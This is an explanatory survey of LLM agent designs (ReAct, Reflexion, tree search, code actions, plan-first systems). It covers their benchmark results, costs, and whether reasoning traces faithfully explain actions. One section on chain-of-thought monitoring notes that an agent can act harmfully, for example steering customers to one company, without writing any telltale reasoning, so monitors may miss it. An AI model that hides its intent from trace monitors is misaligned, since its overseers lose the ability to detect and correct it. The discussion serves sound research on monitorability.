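# ReAct, Plan-and-Act and related patterns for LLM agents: how they work, how reliable they are, and whether their stated reasoning explains their actions

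## Agents, reasoning traces and what it means for a trace to be faithful

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in steps. It writes text, calls outside tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results, and continues until the task is complete or something stops it. Companies use agents for software engineering, research and customer service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Developers build agents using a few recurring patterns. In ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In planning-first patterns such as Plan-and-Act, it writes a plan of several steps before carrying out any of them.

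Either way, the agent leaves a written record of reasoning that reads like an explanation of what it did but may not be one. Writing the text can improve the agent's performance, and the agent can do exactly what the text announces, even if the text is not a true account of why it acted. Part of the reason is how language models produce text.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To generate text, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, a cycle that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out step by step. The probability of a whole text is then a product, in which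 each token depends on all the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The text that a model reads at a given moment is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the context window. The model works only from its context and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt, returns an answer and retains nothing for the next call. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each call.

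Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so writing out intermediate steps before an answer can change the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) included a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The chain of thought is the written calculation that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

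Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer or act, without worked examples in the prompt. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this matters for trust, because prompted reasoning from an ordinary model is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In a reasoning model, training rewards the reasoning mostly for leading to a good final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer.

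Korbak and colleagues also explain why the reasoning text might matter to the computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through a token that the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. But the model can also draw on the original request at every token, so the request can usually influence the answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

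The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a short example of a reasoning trace. A riddle asks what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses the coffee bean, saying that it fits "morning light" best. Readers can see which answers the model listed, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether the "morning light" clue actually influenced the network's choice.

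A tool call is text that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, in a format agreed in advance. Software outside the model, called the scaffold, parses the call, runs the tool and puts the result into the context, where the model reads it on the next pass. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines scaffolding broadly, as whatever organises the calls to an AI system in a way that helps it pursue goals, including extra prompts, memory, tool access and planning mechanisms. van Duijn and colleagues call the same software a harness, and define an agentic LLM as a model plus a harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for everything that runs afterwards. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers both, including the program and prompts that run the loop, pass the model its results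 and decide when to stop.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday that arrives before noon. The scaffold assembles the first context from general instructions, descriptions of two tools (one searches timetables, the other books tickets) and the user's request.

The model begins with a thought, which is a piece of reasoning text. In this case, the thought is that it needs Friday's trains with their fares and arrival times. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines a thought as text that adds to the context without affecting the environment or bringing back an observation. The model then takes an action, calling the search tool with the two cities and the date. The scaffold runs the search and pastes in the observation, a list of four trains. The 7:03 costs £62 and arrives at 9:20, the 8:15 costs £38 and arrives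 at 10:40, the 8:45 costs £38 and arrives at 11:10, and the 9:45 costs £31 and arrives at 12:10.

The model writes in a second thought that the 9:45 is too late, that the 8:15 and the 8:45 share the lowest remaining fare, and that the agent will take the 8:15 because the earlier arrival leaves more margin. The model then writes a booking call for the 8:15, the booking system returns a confirmation number, and the agent reports to the user.

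A run's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations, in order. The reasoning trace is all the reasoning text in the trajectory. The trajectory in the developer's log can be longer than anything the model read at one time, because on long tasks the scaffold has to summarise or discard old material to fit the context window.

An agent's reasoning can affect its later steps, unlike the reasoning behind a single answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verify Before You Commit* that an agent reuses its earlier reasoning and may store it in memory, so an unsupported belief can spread from step to step. For example, if the agent had written in its second thought that the 8:15 arrives at 8:40, it might then have booked a taxi for 8:45.

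### Four properties of a reasoning trace

Usefulness is the simplest of the four. A trace is useful if the agent gets better results with it than without it. An agent that skips the second thought might pick the lowest number in the list and book the 9:45, which misses the deadline. Researchers can measure usefulness by running many tasks both ways and counting successes, without reading the traces. A trace could help for reasons unrelated to its argument, such as by repeating the noon deadline just before the booking call.

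Consistency is whether an action matches the single decision stated before it. If the agent chooses the 8:15 in its thought, for example, the booking call should contain the 8:15, not the 8:45. Checking this requires a careful reading of the log. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each stated intention to the corresponding action, tool output and state update, so that any gap between what the agent said and what it did is visible.

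Plan adherence concerns the whole run. Suppose an agent plans to search for trains, drop the late arrivals, check whether the user's railcard lowers any fare, and book the cheapest. If it skips the railcard check, writes that it will book the 8:15 and then does so, the booking is consistent with the thought just before it, but the run still departs from the plan. Departing from the plan can also be the right choice. If the 8:15 sells out halfway through the run, an agent that keeps trying to book it adheres closely to the plan but doesn't get a ticket. Evaluators therefore assess a plan's quality separately from adherence to it. Chaduvula and colleagues list the two as separate metrics in one evaluation framework, and warn that scoring runs against an ideal reference trajectory can penalise other valid strategies.

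Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace gives the actual causes of the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always find one, and the practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its use.

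The booking shows that an agent can act correctly and still give a false reason. The agent wrote that it chose the 8:15 because it arrives earlier. Suppose a researcher swaps the two £38 trains in the search results and changes nothing else. The agent now books the 8:45 and writes that the later departure avoids an early start. One such switch could be chance, since the program samples tokens. If it happens repeatedly, position in the list is driving the choice, and neither trace mentions it. In both runs the agent describes the trains accurately and books the one it said it would, at the right price and before noon, but its stated reason for the choice is false.

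A trace can also be faithful when its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the agent misreads 12:10 as a time before noon, writes that the 9:45 is the cheapest train that meets the deadline, and books it for that reason. The trace is faithful because it gives the agent's actual reason for the booking, even though the user arrives late.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a paper on self-driving cars, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the system reasons that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line permits crossing. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should continue straight when the tree is removed.

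Agreement between text and action is, in their argument, necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They divide a trace into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and check selected pairs $(u,v)$ along the way from observation to action. $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the later item in a pair fits the earlier one and 0 if it does not, and the score of the whole trace is the product

$$\mathcal{F}=\prod_{(u,v)}R(u,v)$$

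so a single mismatch brings it to zero. A system whose actions really do run through its trace will always score 1. The converse fails, because a system can write a flawless trace and compute the action along a path that bypasses it.

Their strict definition therefore requires an intervention. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, with no leftover influence from the original scene. That may be too strict for an agent with tools. If a booking agent copies a train's reference number straight from the search results, the number has bypassed its reasoning, but nobody would call its stated reason false because of that.

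*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same concern in terms of the path information takes. Reasoning is faithful if the relevant information in the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful if a shortcut runs directly from prompt to answer. The booking agent's reasoning would still be misleading without a shortcut. List order may have led the model to write "the 8:15", and that text may then have determined the booking call. If the text is changed to "the 8:45", the call changes too, so the text was a cause of the action, but it still gave the wrong reason for the choice. Some definitions therefore have several parts, such as that of Barez and colleagues, which *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarises as requiring procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. Editing the text tests causal relevance, while leaving out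 list order is a failure of completeness.

"Faithful" has other meanings in the same literature, which makes papers easy to misread. Yuan and colleagues call a reasoning step unfaithful when the evidence available to the agent does not support it. If the agent picks the 8:15 because "it usually runs on time", and the search results contain nothing about punctuality, the step is unfaithful by their definition even if that belief did cause the choice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another sense, common in work on hallucination, in which output is faithful when it sticks to what the user supplied.

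### Who relies on traces

Developers read traces to find faults. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong, though they added that how to fully characterise the underlying computation was an open question. Yao and colleagues made a stronger claim for agents, that people could inspect the traces to understand the "decision basis" of actions. If a developer trusts the booking trace and rewrites the instructions about arrival margins, the agent will still take whichever £38 train comes first.

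Unfaithful explanations can lead users to misplace their trust in a model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would have no reason to question it. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights sensible words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlights would still misrepresent what drove each prediction.

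Safety teams read traces for signs of bad intent, often using a second model as an automated monitor. Traces don't have to be fully faithful to be useful for this. Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be valuable without representing the whole process if harmful plans tend to appear in it, either because the task is too hard to do without written reasoning or because the model tends to write its reasoning down anyway. Signs of bad intent are then worth investigating, but their absence is weaker evidence that the agent is harmless, since a simple harmful act, such as steering customers to one train company, may need no written reasoning.

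### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot observe an agent's decision directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they assess faithfulness through proxies, that these proxies rest on different assumptions, and that conclusions can vary with the proxy used. *Position* (2026), for example, describes a test in which researchers edit the prompt to change the factors cited as decisive in the trace, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implied. For the booking agent, that would mean altering the arrival times. Reordering the list instead tests for a cause not mentioned in the trace, so the two tests could give different results for the same agent.

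| What researchers do | On the train task | The question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the prompt | Run the agent with and without thoughts or a plan | Does the text improve results? |
| Repeat the run | Send the same request *k* times and estimate pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed | How dependable is the agent? |
| Compare words with deeds | Match the thoughts and the plan against the tool calls | Does the agent do what it wrote? |
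| Edit the reasoning | Change "8:15" to "8:45" in the thought before the booking call | Does the action depend on the text? |
| Plant an influence | Reorder the list, then search the trace for any mention of order | Does the trace leave out a cause known to be at work? |
| Read internal activity | Look for the chosen train in the network's internal numbers before the thought names it | Was the choice already settled when the reasoning began? |
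| Study real incidents | Go through the logs after a wrong booking | What do traces reveal to the people who read them? |

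## How the ReAct loop works and what its first tests showed

The train-booking agent alternates thoughts with tool calls because its scaffold runs the ReAct loop, which Yao and colleagues introduced in October 2022. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting", which researchers had mostly studied separately until then. Chain-of-thought prompting let a model reason but not look anything up, and models that chose actions usually didn't write out their reasons.

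### A thought is an action that changes only the context

At step $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted actions. Its context is everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t\mid c_t)$, gives the probability of each action $a_t$ in the context $c_t$. Finding the right action may require a long inference from the context, and a model that writes out no intermediate reasoning has to make that inference in a single step.

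ReAct enlarges the set of actions to $\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text at all. If the model picks something from $\mathcal{A}$, the environment responds. If it picks something from $\mathcal{L}$, that text is a thought, which only lengthens the context:

$$c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat{a}_t)$$

This definition doesn't require a thought to describe how the model will choose its next action. The model might use a thought to split a goal into parts, extract a fact from a search result or note that a search has failed, but an irrelevant remark would also count as a thought.

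Any text can be a thought, so an agent learning from scratch would have far too many options. Yao and colleagues therefore started from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and taught it the format through worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. People wrote the examples by doing a task and typing their thoughts next to their actions. Six examples were enough for one benchmark and three for another, and adding more did not help. The model's traces read like a person's reasoning partly because it was imitating examples written by people.

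In question answering, a thought comes before every action. Yao and colleagues call these dense thoughts. Household and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, so there the thoughts are sparse, and the model decides when to write one. A run ends when the model issues a "finish" action or reaches a limit on the number of steps. In outline:

```
context = worked examples + task
actions_taken = 0
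while actions_taken < limit:
    text = model(context)            # one thought or one action
    context = context + text
    if text is a thought:
        continue                     # nothing outside the context changes
    if text is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    actions_taken = actions_taken + 1
    observation = environment(text)
    context = context + observation
return no answer
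```

The limit was seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and five on Fever, which consists of claims to check against Wikipedia. Higher limits would have helped little, since only 0.84% of the HotpotQA runs that ended in a correct answer used all seven steps, and only 1.33% of those on Fever used all five.

### Putting a clean knife on the countertop

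ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads what happens. In one game that Yao and colleagues print in full, the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop.

In its first thought, the agent writes that it must find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. In its second, it lists the places where a knife is likely to be and plans to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. The game replies only "OK." to each thought, which gives the agent no new information. The agent then makes eleven moves without writing a thought, checking six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, and finds a knife on the second countertop. It writes that it has found the knife and needs to take it, then does so. It writes that it must clean the knife at the sink, then goes there and cleans it. After a last thought about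 where the knife belongs, it goes to countertop 1 and puts the knife down. The whole run has five thoughts and sixteen actions.

An agent prompted with actions alone played the same game and found the knife in two moves. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop, got the reply "Nothing happens" and kept repeating the same commands. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have identified going to the sink as the next subgoal.

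In the successful run, too, the agent's actions didn't quite match its stated plan. It wrote that it would check the places one by one, but six of the nine cabinets and drawers were closed, and it opened none of them. It succeeded because the knife happened to be in the open.

### The original results

The scores below come from a 2022 model and are out of date. WebShop, the fourth benchmark, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy a product that matches a written request.

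| Benchmark | ReAct | Actions only | Reasoning only | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers | 27.4% | 25.7% | 29.4% | 67.5%, best system trained for the task |
| Fever, correct verdicts | 60.9% | 58.9% | 56.3% | 89.5%, best system trained for the task |
| ALFWorld, games completed | 71% with the best prompt, 57% on average | 45% with the best prompt | not run | 37%, best run of an agent trained on expert play |
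| WebShop, purchases meeting every requirement | 40.0% | 30.1% | not run | 59.6%, human experts |

On HotpotQA, the ReAct loop scored lower than reasoning from memory, and lower than plain prompting with neither thoughts nor tools, which scored 28.7%. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of a page or the next sentence containing a given phrase. Looking things up helped more on Fever, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail.

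The best scores on HotpotQA and Fever came from combining ReAct with self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. An agent that tried ReAct first and switched to self-consistency when it ran out of steps reached 35.1% on HotpotQA. The reverse order, switching to ReAct when the sampled answers disagreed too much, reached 64.6% on Fever.

The ALFWorld results are stronger evidence for ReAct. Yao and colleagues wrote six prompts for each type of task, then deleted the thoughts from the same examples to make the actions-only versions, so both agents saw the same actions. The 71% success rate is too favorable because it comes from the best of the six prompts, as scored on the test games. The 57% average is fairer. Even the worst ReAct prompt (48%) beat the best actions-only prompt (45%). The set of prompts that worked best for PaLM also worked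 with GPT-3, which completed 78.4% of the games.

The content of the thoughts also mattered. In another version, the agent wrote thoughts often, but only to break down the current goal or restate the current subgoal. It never noted that a subgoal was complete, and it never used common knowledge to guess where an object might be. This version reached 53% with its best prompt, so the gain did not come simply from having more text in the context.

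When prompted, the versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the three alternatives. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned these small models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter one.

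### What the hand-labelled runs can and cannot tell

Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought prompting, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Why the answer was wrong | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
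| Answer right but worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

Access to Wikipedia almost eliminated made-up facts as a cause of failure, but reasoning errors took their place. In one frequent error specific to ReAct, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the decoding method always chose the most probable next token.

Agents built on models newer than PaLM still get stuck repeating actions. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, studied 1,350 runs of a coding agent on 90 bug-fixing tasks, using ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation as their unit of analysis. In one run, the agent issued the same search three times in a row. Their software detects such patterns and adds a reminder to the next observation, after which this agent ran the tests. When the software was justified in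 interrupting a longer unproductive stretch, agents made a substantive change 62% to 91% of the time, depending on the setting. The share of bugs repaired stayed about the same, so breaking a loop was often not enough to solve the task.

The labellers found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of the ReAct runs that reached the right answer, compared with 14% of the reasoning-only runs that did. They checked the traces against the facts but did not test whether the traces reflected how the model reached its answers.

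The paper's claim that people could read the traces to learn what the agent's decisions were based on therefore went untested. The closest thing to a test was a single ALFWorld example in which an agent failed after writing a thought containing a false statement. After a person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. This shows that the text could steer the agent's actions in that game, but not that the trace was complete. Yao and colleagues left systematic study to future work.

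### Lessons, search trees and code

When a plain ReAct agent fails and tries again, it starts with the same prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a second loop around the ReAct loop, which carries lessons from one attempt to the next without changing the model's weights. An actor, which can be an ordinary ReAct agent, produces a trajectory $\tau_t$, and an evaluator $M_e$ gives it a score, $r_t=M_e(\tau_t)$. A third model call reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short lesson, such as that the agent should have gone to the sink before trying to clean the knife. The scaffold then resets the task and adds the lesson to the next attempt's prompt, usually keeping only the latest one to three lessons.

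With GPT-3, this agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over 12 trials. A ReAct agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. The 130 isn't comparable to the 71% above, because Yao and colleagues did not allow retries with lessons. In ALFWorld, a simple rule treated an attempt as having gone wrong if the same action had brought the same response more than three times or the agent had taken over 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the environment told the agent after each attempt whether its answer was correct, which users of a deployed agent usually cannot do.

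A Reflexion lesson also serves as an explanation of a failure. Shinn and colleagues measured whether lessons help, and in a version without tools, lessons added 8 percentage points beyond showing the model its previous attempt. A lesson could help even if it blamed the wrong step, as long as it led the agent to try something different. Developers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines a ReAct actor with a memory of three lessons, but has the evaluator give a score after every action.

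Both designs follow one line of action at a time. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, made the agent explore several. Each node in their tree is a state, consisting of the task plus the actions and observations so far. From a chosen node the model samples several possible next actions (five in the main tests), the environment carries out each one, and the model scores the states that result. To decide which branch to follow, the search picks the child state $s$ with the highest value of

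$$UCT(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $w$ sets the weight of the square-root term. That term is large for states the search has rarely visited, so the search mostly follows promising branches but still explores neglected ones. When a branch ends, the search uses the result to update the value of every state along it.

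On 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, the search answered 63% correctly and a single ReAct run 32%. That comparison favors the search, which had 50 attempts per question. With the same number, ReAct reached 38% and Reflexion 51%. All of them received feedback from the environment on whether an answer was right. The search used about 173,000 tokens on each question it solved. On WebShop, Reflexion bought the right product in 35% of cases and repeated ReAct runs did so in 32%. Zhou and colleagues found that the written lessons were often too generic to be useful.

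Tree search also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. An agent can safely repeat a Wikipedia lookup, but it can't buy five train tickets just to compare the results. Someone reading the log also can't tell from the thoughts alone why the search chose the winning branch. Those thoughts may be sensible, but the choice was based on scores and visit counts that don't appear in them.

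*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed the format of the action to Python code. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output or the error message as the observation. Suppose the user of the booking agent could travel on any weekday. With one tool call per action, the agent needs five actions to search the five days and has to compare the results itself. A single Python action can loop over the days, store the fares and print the lowest.

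Wang and colleagues compared Python with two fixed formats, plain text and JSON (a notation for structured data), on 82 tasks that mostly needed several tools. Of the 17 models tested, 12 had their highest success rate with Python. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns on average when using Python. On single tool calls, where loops and variables don't help, most models did about as well or somewhat better with Python.

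When an agent writes code, part of the decision is made in the program instead of in the model's written thoughts. If the program picks the train with the lowest fare, a reader can be certain how the train was chosen, because the interpreter did exactly what the code specified. It is still just as uncertain why the model wrote that program and not another.

### The loop in current agents

Today's agents still reason, call a tool, read the result and continue, but the scaffold no longer has to find the action in a line of free text such as "Search[High Plains]". The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and expected inputs, and the model returns its call as a structured object. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* shows Claude's responses with reasoning and tool calls in separate blocks.

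Reasoning models do not need ReAct's worked examples either. Yao and colleagues suggested combining ReAct with reinforcement learning, which is now the usual way to train reasoning models. OpenAI advises developers to give its reasoning models a goal, constraints and an output format, and not to dictate every intermediate step. The model now also largely determines whether its thoughts are dense or sparse. Developers set a level of effort, and the model varies how much it reasons within that level. Anthropic's models can skip reasoning on a simple request.

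ReAct needed examples in the prompt to show a model how to reason between tool calls. Most of Anthropic's current models now do this automatically, and OpenAI's reasoning models support it too. Developers cannot switch reasoning off on some of the strongest models: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject a request to disable it, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort level of "none". Outside researchers therefore cannot use these models to repeat the original comparison of an agent with and without thoughts. They can only turn the effort down.

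A ReAct scaffold kept each thought in the context as ordinary text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models can return their reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the tool's result so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Many earlier models dropped older reasoning once the user sent a new message, but Anthropic's newer models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. The model's context can therefore differ between two runs even when the visible conversations are identical.

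Developers cannot rewrite this reasoning. Anthropic requires them to return the latest reasoning blocks unmodified, and from GPT-6.2 onwards OpenAI's service discards a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. Outside researchers can therefore no longer run the ALFWorld experiment, in which a person corrected a thought halfway through a run, on these models. To edit reasoning, they need either a model whose weights they can run or help from the company that made it.

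They also need to be able to read it, and access differs sharply between the two companies' hosted models and the open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for others to run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that host gpt-oss through OpenAI's older chat interface to return the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it.

| Models | Reasoning text shown by default | Most that a developer can see |
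|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | A summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary | A summary |
| OpenAI, hosted reasoning models | None | A summary, on models that support it |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Raw reasoning, if the host follows OpenAI's guidance | Raw reasoning |

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas while preventing misuse. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, such as a note that the agent has found a bug and is about to edit a file. These updates are separate from the model's reasoning, but when a developer asks for summaries, they arrive in the same kind of block as the summarised reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart.

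This adds another step between the reader and the decision. Suppose the booking agent's summary gives arrival time as the reason for choosing the 8:15 and does not mention the order of the list. The model may never have written about the order, or the summary may have left out what it wrote, and the developer cannot find out which.

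## How agents that plan first work

Under ReAct, the booking agent chooses only its next tool call, while an agent that plans first also lays out later steps. Some plans only name the subtasks, while others also name the tools and specify where each input will come from. Designs also differ in how often the agent may change its plan, from never to after every action.

### From a single prompt to plans on demand

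Plan-and-Solve is the simplest design in the family, and it uses no tools. In 2023, the usual way to get a chain of thought without worked examples was to add "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had attempted this way and found that it had skipped a necessary step in 12 of them. They replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. The model writes the plan and the solution in one call, and a second call extracts the final answer.

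Asking the model for a plan raised average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. Accuracy reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to list the relevant variables and take care over intermediate results, so those instructions contributed more than the request for a plan. Nothing outside the model checks that the solution follows the plan. The model also receives no new information between planning and solving, so it has little reason to revise the plan.

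An agent with tools has to plan around results that it doesn't have yet. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, used placeholders. A planner model writes a list of steps and gives each one a variable, such as #E1, to hold the evidence that the step will return. Later steps can use these variables as inputs. For the train booking, the plan might be:

```
#E1 = search[Leeds to London, Friday]
#E2 = LLM[cheapest train in #E1 that arrives before noon]
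#E3 = book[#E2]
```

Software runs the tools and fills in the variables. The second step is a model call, which ReWOO treats as another tool. A final model call, the solver, takes the plan and its evidence and writes the answer. The planner never receives any results. If the chosen train has sold out, #E3 holds an error message, and the solver can only report it.

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly and ReAct 40.8%. The same model scored 41.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and no tools, so these questions are a poor test of how well either agent used its searches. Xu and colleagues also labelled 100 failed runs of each agent and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct ran out of context in 18 of its runs, and ReWOO in none. ReWOO's weakness was planning on false expectations, for example by scheduling a step to extract a person's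 age from a Wikipedia page that doesn't give it.

The ReWOO paper also reports a test in which every tool returned "No evidence found". ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%, which the paper treats as evidence of ReWOO's robustness. But ReWOO's correct answers can't have come from the tools, so the agent was answering from memory after its research had failed. Some users would prefer an error message in that case.

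A plan written without observations is poorly suited to an unfamiliar environment. In one ALFWorld game, the agent must put a vase in a safe, and the room contains more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets. The planner has no information about where the vase is, so its plan has to cover every place it could be. A ReAct agent can stop searching once it finds a vase.

In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), the planner writes a dependency graph, in which each task lists the earlier tasks whose results it needs. To find how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, for example, tasks 1 and 2 search for the two values, and task 3 does the arithmetic. A scheduler written in ordinary code starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready, so the two searches run at the same time. On film recommendation questions that allow eight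 parallel searches, this system, LLMCompiler, took an average of 5.5 seconds, compared with 20.5 for ReAct.

LLMCompiler can send its results back to the planner to get a new graph, but only after the whole current graph has run. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) points out that the graph cannot change while the tools are still running. It also notes that current ReAct agents can request several tools in one turn, so parallel calls no longer require a planner.

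ADaPT (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) plans only after an attempt fails. An executor that works like a ReAct agent first tries the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into subtasks, usually three to five, for the executor to try. Any subtask that fails is split again, up to a maximum depth. The planner joins subtasks with AND if all must succeed and with OR if one is enough, so "find a mug" might become "look on the countertop" OR "look in the cabinet".

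With GPT-3.5 and the same executor throughout, ReAct and a fixed plan each completed 43.3% of ALFWorld games, and ADaPT completed 71.6%. A fixed plan did much worse than ReAct on WebShop (17% against 32%) but better on TextCraft (27% against 19%), a game of crafting items from recipes that break down into smaller recipes. A fixed plan seems to help when the structure of a task is known in advance. ADaPT did best on both, with 44% on WebShop and 52% on TextCraft, but it depends on the executor detecting its own failures and on those failures being reversible. For example, splitting the task into smaller parts can't recover the money if the booking agent has already bought the wrong ticket.

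| Design | What it fixes before the first action | When it may revise |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | Before every action |
| Plan-and-Solve | The subtasks, in words | No set point, since one call writes everything |
| ReWOO | The steps, the tools and the source of each input | Never |
| LLMCompiler | The same, plus which steps can run together | After the whole graph has run |
| ADaPT | Nothing until the executor fails | Whenever the executor reports failure |

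### What a five-step task costs

Each model call has to re-read whatever it needs from earlier steps. Let $c$ be the number of tokens in the instructions, tool descriptions and request, and let $k$ be the number that each step adds. Guerin and Guerin put the context of a ReAct agent at $c+ik$ tokens after $i$ steps. A task with five tool calls takes six model calls, one for each action and one for the final answer, so the agent reads

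$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}(c+ik)=6c+15k$$

The table compares this with three other arrangements, assuming $c$ is 2,000 tokens and $k$ is 1,000. It leaves out the length of the plan.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Tokens read | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 | $6c+15k$ | 27,000 |
| Fixed plan, ordinary code runs the steps | 2 | $2c+5k$ | 9,000 |
| Fixed plan, a model chooses each action | 7 | $7c+15k$ | 29,000 |
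| New plan before every action | 12 | $12c+30k$ | 54,000 |

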